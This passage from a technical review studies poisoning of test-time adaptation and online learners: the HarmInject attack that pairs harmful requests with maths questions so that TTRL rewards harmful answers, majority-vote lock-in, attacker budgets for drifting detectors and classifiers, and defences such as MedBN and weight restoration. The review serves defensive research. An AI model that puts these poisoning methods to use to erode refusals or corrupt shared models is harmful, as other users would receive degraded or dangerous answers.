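Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour is already dominant. Most results in the table support this. Models that usually refused came to refuse more often, and Qwen 1.5B's compliance on the third collection rose from 82% to 94%. The two exceptions are Llama 8B, which complied 90% of the time and barely changed, and Qwen 0.5B, whose compliance fell from 74% to zero.

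### Why refusals win more votes

Khattar and colleagues' explanation for the imbalance also covers these exceptions. The method takes the last token of each response as the answer, so the vote compares only the endings. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers to the same request end in many different ways. In a made-up case, 44 of 64 responses comply, each with a different ending, and 20 refuse, 12 of them with the same last word. The refusal wins with 12 votes, although the model complied more than two-thirds of the time. In the formula above, $q$ would then be low even though $p$ is high.

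If this explanation is right, the extra safety is an accident of how the software reads answers. Khattar and colleagues tried another rule that gives an empty label to any response without a number. Refusals rarely contain numbers, so this rule should group them together even more firmly. In preliminary runs it strengthened the shift towards refusing in some cases, but not consistently across models and jailbreak collections, and the researchers leave the question open.

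An attacker can use the same weakness to make a model more harmful. Khattar and colleagues' HarmInject attack puts a harmful request and a mathematics question into the same prompt, so that the final answer is a number. Responses that answer both questions then agree with one another and receive the reward. Training on these prompts raised Llama 8B's rate of harmful answers on JailbreakV-28k from almost zero to 45% and lowered its mathematics accuracy to 3.3%. Discarding votes that are not numbers prevented the changes caused by ordinary jailbreak prompts in one model, but it did not stop HarmInject.

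The effect of HarmInject depended on which requests the attacker used. The Llama 8B result came from jailbreaks that Llama 8B already obeyed about 90% of the time, so the training may have spread an existing weakness to prompts the model had refused. With JailbreakV-28k prompts, which Llama 8B nearly always refused, harmful answers increased for about 100 steps and then returned to their original level. With the Llama artifacts, Qwen did not become more harmful, but its mathematics accuracy stopped improving.

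Updating a model on harmless text can also weaken its refusals. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts, harmful answers to JailbreakV-28k rose by 2 to 16 points in all five models. They suggest that rewarding the model for following instructions also makes it follow harmful ones, but they did not test this explanation.

### The cost to reasoning

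In all 15 comparisons, adding jailbreak prompts to TTRL left accuracy in mathematics 1.5 to 14 points lower than ordinary TTRL did, even though Khattar and colleagues ran it for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the extra prompts. They call this loss the reasoning tax. The Qwen models were still more accurate than before adaptation, but they improved by less. The Llama models ended up less accurate than before adaptation in eight of nine comparisons.

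Khattar and colleagues attribute the loss to repetition. In the training logs, models began reusing stock phrases across unrelated mathematics questions, and Llama 1B often declared that the answer was 0. The rewards had trained it to give responses that reliably agree with one another, which a model can do without solving the problem.

The smaller drops in accuracy may not be due to the attack. Llama 8B's accuracy after ordinary TTRL is 14.0% in one set of results and 11.0% in another, so accuracy can differ by about three points between runs with no attack. The drops of 10 points or more in the Llama models are too large for this variation to explain.

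### Wrong majorities without an attacker

The vote can also lock a model into wrong answers on ordinary questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems during training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models, 44.5% of the problems were solvable at the start and stayed that way, 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, and 21.6% got worse.

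An operator watching only average accuracy would miss this. Llama-3.2-3B became less accurate on 53.8% of the problems in a 500-problem benchmark, but its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Both can happen if the gains on the other problems are large enough. Suppose a model answers three problems correctly 20% of the time and two others 60% of the time, an average of 36%. If training lowers the first three to 0% and raises the other two to 100%, the model does worse on most of the problems, but its average rises to 40%.

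Lin and colleagues found that, on the problems this Llama model ended up getting wrong or worse at, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the last third. They also measured the flip rate, which is how often the winning answer to a problem changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete and collapses when one dominates, after which the model rarely recovers. Stronger models degraded much less, and with Qwen3-4B only 0.8% of problems on the same benchmark got worse.

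Sampling more answers does not solve the problem, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. For a question with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the model's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote of $m$ samples comes out against the more likely answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is

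$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a single sample is correct. Say a model is right 40% of the time. The vote is wrong with a probability of at least 73% with 65 samples and at least 99% with 257. Extra samples remove the random errors and leave the systematic one, and without outside information the model has no way to tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

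For questions on which two answers start close together, chance decides which of them wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), Hwang, Park and colleagues derive the odds. If the two leading answers start with a small gap in their scores, and each answer has a score of its own, the runner-up wins with a probability that approaches

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

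as the step size $\eta$ shrinks. $\Phi^c$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the value in brackets, and $\bar\sigma$ summarizes the noise of the votes. With $\bar\sigma = 1$ and a gap of 0.1, the runner-up wins about 24% of the time at $\eta = 0.02$ and 8% of the time at $\eta = 0.005$. Smaller steps average out more of the early luck, but they also make the initial favourite more likely to win when it is wrong.

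Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the groups of questions on which they continued training, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. Their multiple-choice questions had single-token answers, which are simpler than the long derivations in the mathematics benchmarks, but the result agrees with what Lin and colleagues saw on those benchmarks.

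These studies don't include an attacker, but they indicate when one would have the most influence. When two answers are nearly tied, a few extra votes or a small change in shared weights could decide which one the model locks into. After lock-in, the same votes or weight change would probably do nothing.

### Whose answers change?

Antonelli and colleagues' updates last for one request and Feng and colleagues' for one session, so an attacker can change only the answers they receive. A dangerous answer that the model should have refused to give may still matter a great deal to other people.

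Antonelli and colleagues include retrieved text in their few-shot threat model, so the model could in principle train on a planted document when answering a stranger's request. Their experiments did not test this, because the same attacker supplied both the examples and the harmful request. P-TAP's narrow effect suggests that a planted text of that kind would mostly make the model more willing to answer a harmful request that the stranger is unlikely to make. Text containing the openings of compliant answers would have a broader effect.

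TTRL comes closer to a test of harm to other people. The model trains on a pool of questions and keeps the changes. Khattar and colleagues then measured its answers to the mathematics questions and to prompts outside the pool. If the pool came from many users, their results would mean that one user's jailbreak prompts had lowered the accuracy of everyone else's mathematics answers. However, the injected prompts made up about 38% of the pool, so an attacker would need to contribute a large share of it. The models were also small, and the mathematics benchmark had fewer than 100 problems.

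None of these experiments tested a live service in which one user's messages update the weights used to answer another user. Feng and colleagues' adapter would be a natural starting point for such a test. After eleven updates, it had almost no effect on unrelated requests, which is mildly reassuring for a service that shares one adapter among its users. But a shared adapter would go through thousands of updates, and its effects on other topics could build up.

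## Is there a limit to how far an attacker can push a model that keeps updating?

The question of whether small malicious updates can add up without limit predates test-time adaptation. Theorists of online learning, in which a model updates on each data point as it arrives, have proved limits on how far an attacker can push several simple models. These limits depend on how much weight the model gives to new data and on whether honest inputs keep pulling it back. When a model trains on its own predictions, honest inputs can instead push it in the same direction as the attacker.

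### Dragging a moving average

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that protects a web server. The detector represents each request as a vector and rejects any request further than $r$ from a centre $c$, which is an average of past requests. It updates the centre using the requests it accepts. The attacker knows the centre and can send requests but cannot alter anyone else's. The attacker wants to move the centre until the detector accepts an exploit that it would now reject.

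When the detector accepts a point $x$, the centre becomes

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{k}(x-c)$$

where $k$ is the number of points that the centre averages over. An accepted point lies at most $r$ away, so it moves the centre by at most $r/k$. The attacker gets the full $r/k$ by placing each point on the boundary, in the direction of the exploit.

If the detector keeps a true running mean, $k$ grows with every point. Starting from $n$ clean points, $m$ malicious ones move the centre by

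$$r\sum_{k=n}^{n+m-1}\frac{1}{k} \approx r\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 points, but the detector adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. Holding $k$ at $n$ keeps the update rate constant, so the detector can keep adapting. Each malicious point then moves the centre by $r/n$, and the same shift takes 3,000 points. A detector that stores $n$ points and replaces a random one with each new point gives the same result on average.

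Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of exploit against real web traffic, and the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, far less than three radii. At a constant rate with $n = 1{,}000$, an attacker who sends all the points could cover that distance with about 60 to 180 points.

The running mean's protection also depends on a large, clean starting set. With $n = 10$, an attacker needs only about 190 points to move the mean by three radii. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found a similar weakness in linear classifiers. Their attacker knew a whole stream of 400 examples in advance and could alter a limited number of them. Learners whose step size shrank fastest were the most vulnerable, and the attacks on them mostly altered the earliest examples, which had the most influence on the final model.

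### When the attacker sends only a share of the inputs

Suppose that a share $v$ of the points is malicious and that the honest points average to the original centre. If the centre has already moved by $d$, the average change per point at a constant rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(v\,r-(1-v)\,d\big)$$

The attacker's push stays the same while the honest pull grows with $d$, so the shift stalls at

$$d = \frac{r\,v}{1-v}$$

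An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii on average, however long they continue. With 10% the limit is 0.11 radii, and with half the traffic it is one radius. By this formula, the 20 exploits required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack for one exploit predicted to need 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

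The formula assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial. When it fails, the formula's limit can be far too low. Suppose half of the honest points lie at $+0.8r$ in the attacker's direction and half at $-0.8r$. Once the centre has moved by more than $0.2r$, the detector rejects the second group, and the only honest points it still learns from are those on the attacker's side. If the attacker controls 20% of the traffic, the formula gives a limit of $0.25r$, but the centre settles at $1.3r$. If the attacker controls more than a third, the centre moves so far that the detector rejects all honest points, and the shift then grows without limit.

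Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate, the share of honest requests that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the operator reloads a safe state and temporarily stops the updates. The average shift then stays below

$$r\,\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

For $v = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$ this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 from the simpler formula. In the example above, the false alarm rate would jump to 50% when the centre passed $0.2r$, so the operator would stop the attack there.

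### Models that supply their own labels

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, proved limits for a linear classifier that learns one labelled example at a time. With weights $\theta$, input $x$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\,\theta^\top x}}$$

so each example adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights. If the learner accepts any input up to a certain length, an attacker who chooses the labels can steer it to within $\epsilon$ of any target with a number of points proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. But if every acceptable $yx$ lies in a convex region that contains no point in the direction the attacker wants to go, no number of points is enough. Adding up steps from one side of a line cannot produce a step to the other side.

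The second result covers the case where the attacker supplies only inputs and an annotator always labels them correctly. If the classifier also starts out correct, with weights $\theta_0$, then every acceptable $yx$ lies on the same side as $\theta_0$, so the attacker can never turn the classifier into its exact opposite, $-\theta_0$.

A pseudo-labelling model also receives inputs without labels, but it labels them itself, and its labels change as its weights do. Take two weights, $\theta_0 = (1, 0)$, a learning rate of 0.1 and inputs of length 1. The attacker sends an input almost at right angles to the current weights, just on the side that the model labels $+1$. The update turns the weights by about 3 degrees. The attacker then sends another input at right angles to the new weights, and after about 65 inputs the classifier has turned completely around. With fixed correct labels, the same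 attacker could never do this. (The example has no honest inputs, which would resist the first part of the turn.)

Honest inputs limit an attacker more on easy tasks than on hard ones, even with reliable labels. Wang and colleagues let an attacker add one poisoned point for every ten honest ones. On a task with a single feature, the attacker could cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. On a task with 10,000 features, where each honest example contains only one of them, the attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million. One poisoned point can shift all 10,000 weights by up to 0.01 each, while an honest point corrects one weight by up to 1. The attacker sends about 1,000 points between two honest corrections to the same weight.

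### A tipping point in entropy minimization

In the earlier two-class example, honest inputs at $z = 2$ and $z = -2$ held the shared bias near 0.2 against an attacker with 5% of the inputs. This resembles the stalled centre, but the honest pull behaves differently at larger shifts. If $g(z) = z\,p(1-p)$ is the push of an input with score $z$, the average push of the honest inputs once the bias has reached $b$ is

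$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(2+b)+g(-2+b)\big]$$

This average is negative for small positive $b$, so it opposes the attacker. It is most negative, about −0.031, near $b = 0.9$. It then rises to zero near $b = 1.6$ and turns positive, so on average the honest inputs push the same way as the attacker. This happens before any of them has changed class, because the model has become uncertain about the inputs at $-2$, and inputs it is uncertain about push weakly. Past $b = 2$ those inputs change class and push the bias further up.

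An attacker who keeps sending inputs at the most effective score, where the push is 0.224, gets past the strongest resistance if

$$0.224\,v > 0.031\,(1-v)$$

which means with more than about 12% of the stream. The required share depends on how confident the model is about honest inputs:

| Honest inputs at | Model's confidence | Share the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| $\pm 1$ | 73% | Any |
| $\pm 2$ | 88% | About 12% |
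| $\pm 4$ | 98% | About 32% |

Heavier corruption lowers the model's confidence, so the margin is smallest where adaptation is most useful. The damage can also outlast the attack. If the attacker leaves the entropy example after the bias has passed 1.6, honest inputs keep moving the bias further away, whereas in the centroid detector they gradually bring the centre back.

At steps of about 0.001 per batch, the bias would need at least 1,600 batches to reach 1.6. Real networks update thousands of values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and may behave differently. In the live-stream tests of Su and colleagues, Tent's error rose steeply with the attacker's share. This is compatible with a tipping point, but they tried too few shares to locate one.

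Pulling the model back towards its released weights at every step restores a limit. If each step also subtracts $\kappa b$ times the learning rate, the bias cannot settle above $0.224/\kappa$, whatever the attacker's share, because no input can push it up by more than 0.224 times the learning rate. With $\kappa = 0.2$ the limit is about 1.1, below the tipping point. The same limit applies to legitimate adaptation, so the model could not make a correction of 2 if new conditions required it.

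### Attacks that plan ahead

Against the centroid detector, the best point to send now is also the best for the long run. When each change has a price, for example because large alterations attract notice, an attacker may do better by accepting a loss at first. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle towards a destination while saving fuel. The state is the current model $\theta_t$ and the next incoming data point $z_t$, and the action is the altered point $a_t$ that the learner receives instead. The attacker minimizes the expected total cost

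$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ is the price of the alteration, $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later costs. The attacker doesn't know what data will come next. They estimate it from the data so far, plan many steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again.

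In a toy test, a learner tracked two clusters of numbers centred on −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted it to place them at −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 when it minimized only the immediate loss, 1,265 when it planned ahead, and 1,256 when it knew all the future data. The attacker that planned ahead made large alterations early and small ones later to hold the model in place. On ten real datasets, minimizing only the immediate loss again did little better than no attack.

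Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution, but it does not limit the damage to the learner. The bound is also loose. At their discount of 0.99 and with 1,000 possible data points, the attacker would have to observe about 14 million points before the bound improved on the obvious limit from bounded costs. The experiments, in which the planner had seen at most about 1,000 points beforehand, are better evidence that the attacker loses little by not knowing the distribution.

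### Damage that waits for the last batch

Limits on drift reassure an operator only if a model that has barely changed is still safe. The centroid detector meets this condition, since one more point moves the centre by at most $r/n$ whatever came before. In a neural network, the effect of the next update depends on the current weights. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, use this to prepare a model for a sudden collapse. For a small learning rate $\beta$, the loss on validation data after one more training batch $S_T$ is approximately

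$$\mathcal{L}(S_{val};\theta_T)-\beta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_{val};\theta_T)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_T;\theta_T)$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so training on the batch lowers the loss. An ordinary poisoner alters $S_T$ to make the gradients' inner product negative. An accumulative attacker first uses many batches to move $\theta_T$ to where the inner product is strongly negative. The attacker designs each of these batches to have a gradient like that of clean data, which keeps accuracy up, while also reducing the final inner product. Monitoring accuracy therefore reveals little until the last batch arrives.

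In the paper's most striking result, a single update on a clean batch, after 1,000 preparatory steps, cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. But this was a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the gradients directly, which someone who can only submit images cannot do. When the attacker could only alter training images, by up to 0.1 of the pixel range, one final batch lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 70.1%. Without preparation, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. With only 10% of each batch altered, the drop after preparation was about 6 points.

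The attacker must also see the model's state at every step, and the learner trains on labelled data, so the figures do not transfer directly to TTA. A federated TTA system is closer to the stronger setting because its clients send weight changes. Limiting the size of each update reduced the damage in Pang and colleagues' federated tests. The collapse to 27.66% occurred with a limit of 10 on the gradient's length. With a limit of 1, accuracy after the last batch was 69.5%. Tight limits also slowed learning, however. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a later paper on detecting the attack, notes that spreading the effect over many model states lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to any one sample.

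### Assumptions and resets

Resetting the model to its starting weights at regular intervals has different effects on these results. In the table, $R$ is the number of inputs between resets.

| Result | Main assumptions | Effect of regular resets |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean, $r\ln(1+m/n)$ | Clean starting set; attacker sends every point | Each reset erases the shift, but restoring the old count makes the centre as easy to move as on the first day |
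| Constant rate, $rm/n$ | Same | The shift cannot exceed $rR/n$, which is one radius if $R = n$ |
| Limited share, $rv/(1-v)$ | Detector accepts all honest points; their average stays put | Little effect if $R$ is many times $n$; at $v = 10\%$ and $R = n = 1{,}000$, the average limit falls from 0.11 to 0.07 radii |
| False alarm threshold | Honest data symmetric and unchanging; operator can measure false alarms | The bound already includes a reset |
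| Linear classifier | Labels do not depend on the model; attacker knows the model and the filter | The attacker must start again, but may need few points |
| Planned attack | Data distribution does not change; costs are bounded | Less time to recover the price of early alterations |
| Accumulative attack (no theorem) | Attacker sees the model's state; labelled training | The attacker must finish preparing between two resets |

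Resets would have to be frequent to stop the last attack. In Pang and colleagues' federated tests, 50 preparatory steps followed by a poisoned batch cut accuracy to 68.7%, and 500 steps cut it to 15.6%.

An attacker who only wants the service to stop adapting can succeed by pushing the false alarm rate past the threshold, so that the operator reloads the safe state, and can repeat this after the updates resume. Kloft and Laskov's theorem treats that outcome as a failed attack.

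## Which defences hold up?

Frequent resets limit how far an attacker can push a model, but they discard what it has learned about new conditions. Other defences are designed to keep the benefit of adapting. They act on the inputs, the batch statistics, the original weights or the update rule, and most reduce accuracy somewhat when nobody is attacking.

A defence's test results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about it. Security researchers call an evaluation adaptive when the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, a usage unrelated to test-time adaptation. A defence that fails against an attacker who ignores it doesn't work, but one that succeeds may only have faced an attack built for a different system. For example, Khattar and colleagues' rule of discarding votes that are not numbers worked against ordinary jailbreak prompts in one model but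 not against HarmInject.

### Altering the inputs

Cong and colleagues tried three methods of cleaning images before the model processes them. They used a ResNet-18 that adapts with TTT, sent it 100 poisoned images and measured its accuracy on foggy pictures. They applied each method to the evaluation images too, because an operator cannot tell poisoned images from benign ones. None of the three methods prevented the loss of accuracy.

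Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to fewer levels, in this case 16 or 4 instead of 256. The attack may change a value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. With 16 levels, neighbouring levels are 17 apart, so most of a change of 32 remains after rounding. With 4 levels they are 85 apart, so rounding should usually remove a change of 32, but about 38% of the changed values cross a rounding boundary and move by the full 85. The average change is therefore about the same as before.

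JPEG compression also failed at all three quality settings, and accuracy fell further as the quality decreased. Random resizing and padding had little chance of working, because the attacker's search already resizes the image at random. The search didn't include compression or rounding, and the attack still succeeded against both, which makes those two failures convincing.

An operator might instead reject images with an unusually high adaptation loss. In the TTT experiments, losses clustered around 0 for benign images and around 1.5 for poisoned ones. However, benign images with fog or blur also have higher losses than clean ones, so a strict filter would reject some of the inputs that adaptation is meant to handle.

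### Mixing old and new batch statistics

The Distribution Invading Attack works through the mean and variance of the batch. An attacker cannot change the statistics from training, so Wu and colleagues proposed blending the two, as Schneider and colleagues did to steady small batches. The training statistics get a weight of $\tau$ and the batch statistics a weight of $1-\tau$. For a batch of 200, $\tau = 0.6$ amounts to counting the training statistics as 300 inputs. (The paper's text describes the two ends of the $\tau$ scale the wrong way round, but its formula and results fit this definition.)

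In the earlier example, 10 malicious activations of 6 among 200 turned a benign activation of 1.0 into 0.43. If the training mean and variance are 0 and 1, blending with $\tau = 0.6$ gives a mean of 0.12 and a variance of 1.66, and the same activation becomes 0.68.

Blending also blocks part of the legitimate adaptation. If fog moves the benign activations to a mean of 1, the blended mean is only 0.4, and the network still receives activations that are 0.6 too high. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy started to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. They tested at the middle level of corruption, and the best setting might be lower when the shift is larger.

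Wu and colleagues also found that the attack distorts the statistics of later layers most, so they used only training statistics in the last few BN layers. With 20 malicious images out of 200 and $\tau = 0.6$, doing this in the last 8 layers lowered the attack's success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 by about 40%. Extending it to 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2%. The best combination of blending and fixed later layers cut the success rate by about 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, but they warn that an attacker with more malicious images may still succeed.

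Park and colleagues later tested this combination at the heaviest level of corruption, against an attacker who knew the defence, and it held up partly. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images, the targeted attack succeeded in 32.2% of trials, compared with 97.8% without the defence. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images, it succeeded in 33.9% of trials, compared with 83.9% without the defence.

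A running average that gave 80% of the weight to earlier statistics did better on ImageNet-C, where the attack succeeded in 11.0% of trials. However, it also retains statistics from malicious batches. When the attacker tried to degrade predictions generally on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 21.7% after one attacked batch and 28.8% when every batch was attacked. The error with recomputed statistics also rose by about 4 points, so the retained statistics probably account for only about 3 points of the 7-point increase.

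### Replacing the mean with the median

MedBN, the defence that Park and colleagues propose, normalizes each channel with

$$m = \mathrm{median}(z_1,\dots,z_n), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-m)^2$$

in place of the mean and variance. It requires no retraining and fits any adaptation method that recomputes BN statistics. Park and colleagues prove that the median, unlike the mean, cannot leave the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

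If benign activations follow a standard normal distribution and 5% of the batch has an extreme value, the median moves by about 0.07, however extreme the value is. If the value is 6, the mean moves by 0.3. Ordinary BN then turns a benign activation of 0.2 into −0.06, but it stays positive, at 0.08, if the median replaces the mean.

The median does not protect the spread, because $s^2$ is still an average of squares. With malicious activations of 6, $s$ is about 1.65, and a benign activation of 1.0 shrinks to 0.57. With malicious activations of 100, $s$ is about 22, and benign activations of 1.0 and −1.0 become 0.04 and −0.05. Differentiating the normalization as before, with the median held still, gives

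$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial a_j} = -\frac{1}{ns}\,\hat{x}_i\,\hat{a}_j$$

The 1 in the bracket of the earlier formula is gone. An attacker can no longer shift all the benign activations in one direction, but can still shrink them together until the channel carries almost no information. Park and colleagues also tried replacing $s$ with the median of the absolute deviations, which would prevent this shrinking. The defence was strong but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

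The table gives results for recomputed statistics alone, with ordinary BN first and MedBN second. The attacker supplied 40 of 200 images on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C.

| Benchmark | Targeted success | Benign error under indiscriminate attack | Error without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9 → 19.2% | 31.0 → 22.3% | 14.9 → 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8 → 2.8% | 59.8 → 48.6% | 40.1 → 40.8% |
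| ImageNet-C | 97.8 → 0.4% | 81.5 → 69.7% | 66.6 → 69.6% |

On ImageNet-C, MedBN removed nearly all the damage but lowered accuracy in ordinary use by 2.9 points. On the CIFAR benchmarks, it lowered that accuracy by less than one point, but the indiscriminate attack still added 7 to 8 points of error. Part of the remaining damage may come through the spread.

MedBN also protected the street-scene segmentation model. The targeted attack's success rate fell from 69.2% to zero. Without an attack, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell slightly, from 25.4% to 24.2%.

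The guarantee weakens as the attacker's share grows. The next table compares the largest possible shift of the median, assuming benign activations are normally distributed, with the success rates that Park and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C.

| Malicious share of the batch | Largest shift of the median | Success against ordinary BN | Success against MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
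| 10% | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

Without any attack, a model with a 15% error rate on ten classes gives an input a particular wrong label about 2% of the time. The attack therefore has some effect on CIFAR-10-C even at a 5% share.

The attacker in these tests knew about MedBN and searched for malicious images with the median in place. However, a small change to a value doesn't affect the median unless that value is the middle one, so gradients give almost no information about how to change the others. Park and colleagues also ran an "adaptive" version of the attack, which adds a penalty to keep the median of the malicious activations close to that of the benign ones. Its success rate against Tent with MedBN was 7.5%, down from 18.4% for the plain attack. The rate also fell against Tent with ordinary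 BN, from 72.4% to 31.9%, so the penalty mainly weakened the attack. A harder test would replace the median with a smooth approximation during the search, or target the spread directly. MedBN is the strongest of these defences for batch statistics, but an informed attacker might achieve higher success rates than these tests found.

### Starting from a sturdier model

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly before it is deployed. Wu and colleagues reasoned that these examples also disturb the BN statistics during training, so the network should learn to tolerate disturbed statistics later. They attacked two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-C. When 8 of 200 images were malicious, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by about 80%, and recomputing the statistics still improved the models' accuracy on corrupted images.

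With 32 malicious images, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Adversarial training prepares a network for disturbances of limited size, but the network still computes its statistics from a batch that includes the malicious images. Those images could also look like anything in this test, whereas adversarial training usually uses small changes to ordinary images. In the running example, 8 activations of 6 would move the mean of a 200-image batch by 0.24, and 32 would move it by 0.96, so an attacker can exceed the network's tolerance by controlling more of the batch.

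Wu and colleagues ran most of their defence tests on a model that only recomputes its statistics. They did this because their attack ignores gradient steps and might look weaker against other methods for that reason alone. This precaution makes their results more believable.

Training on heavily altered images is an alternative that takes less computation, but it hardly helped. Two such methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, are known to improve accuracy on corrupted images, but with 10 malicious images they lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.5% to 98.4% and 96.0%, respectively.

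Cong and colleagues call all four of their defences, the three image changes and adversarial training, ineffective, but in their tests adversarial training did stop the poisoning: 100 poisoned images no longer reduced the TTT model's accuracy. They reject it because it lowered accuracy without an attack and made each training epoch take about 13 times as long. The same procedure also generated both the training images and the poison, so an attacker using another method might do better. Park and colleagues object that whoever adapts a model often cannot retrain it, because the training data are private or retraining takes too much computation.

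### Changing the update rule

Protecting the batch statistics does nothing for the weights, which an attacker can poison from a separate batch. Su and colleagues looked at what the more robust adaptation methods have in common and added four of their features to plain entropy minimization:

- An entropy threshold excludes uncertain inputs from the update. The limit is 5% of the maximum entropy, so with ten classes the model must be about 98% confident.
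- Data augmentation trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same prediction as the original.
- Weight averaging keeps a second, slowly changing model that supplies the training targets. After each step, it keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the updated model.
- Random restoration returns each weight to its original value with a probability of 1% at each step.

They tested these on CIFAR-10-C with half the stream poisoned. The table gives the error on benign inputs; a frozen model's error was 43.8%.

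| Protection | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The threshold's results show why adaptive evaluation matters. It lowered the error by 38 points under the high-entropy attack, but by only 8 under the low-entropy attack, which Su and colleagues designed to pass such filters. Even with the threshold, the model did worse under the low-entropy attack than a frozen model.

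Augmentation and averaging brought the error close to the 19.7% that Tent reaches without an attack. Su and colleagues added them one after the other, so the table does not show how well either works alone. It also covers only errors under attack, not the drawbacks of each measure in ordinary use. CoTTA, which uses augmentation, averaging and restoration, had an error of 16.5% without an attack, so the loss of accuracy is probably small, though the altered copies need extra computing.

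Neither attack was designed to defeat augmentation or averaging. In one test on ImageNet-C, an ordinary adversarial attack concentrated in a short period raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4%, a larger increase than either specialized attack caused. Averaging also delays damage more than it prevents it. If an attacker moves the main model and holds it there, the averaged model takes on about 10% of the change after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

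Random restoration limits how far an attacker can shift a weight. If the attacker pushes a weight by the same amount $u$ at every step, and each step restores it with a probability of 1%, its average shift settles at about $99u$. In the two-class example, where a step is at most about 0.001, the bias would settle near 0.1, far below the tipping point of 1.6. Real networks are evidently less well protected, since restoration alone left an error of 50.7% under the high-entropy attack.

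These features do little against an attacker who shares a batch with the victim. Park and colleagues found that most malicious images from the Distribution Invading Attack had low entropy and small gradients. They applied the filters from EATA and SoTTA, a method that adapts only to inputs it classifies confidently. Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. Even a perfect filter of the EATA type would not solve the problem, because the model has to compute the batch statistics and its predictions before the filter can judge the inputs. With EATA's filter, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 83.9% when the model only recomputed its statistics. The success rate was 77.4% with SAR, which prefers flat regions of the loss to guard against large, noisy gradients.

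### Removing backdoors from continual learners

A developer who trains on labelled tasks can inspect data before using them, but results on PACOL showed that a filter may catch one kind of poison and miss another. The alternative is to repair the model after training, accepting that some tasks may be infected. In September 2026, Lin, Ye and colleagues proposed a defence for learners that add new modules as tasks arrive. It combines purification, which removes a backdoor from the trained model, with selective recovery, which restores useful knowledge that the removal damages.

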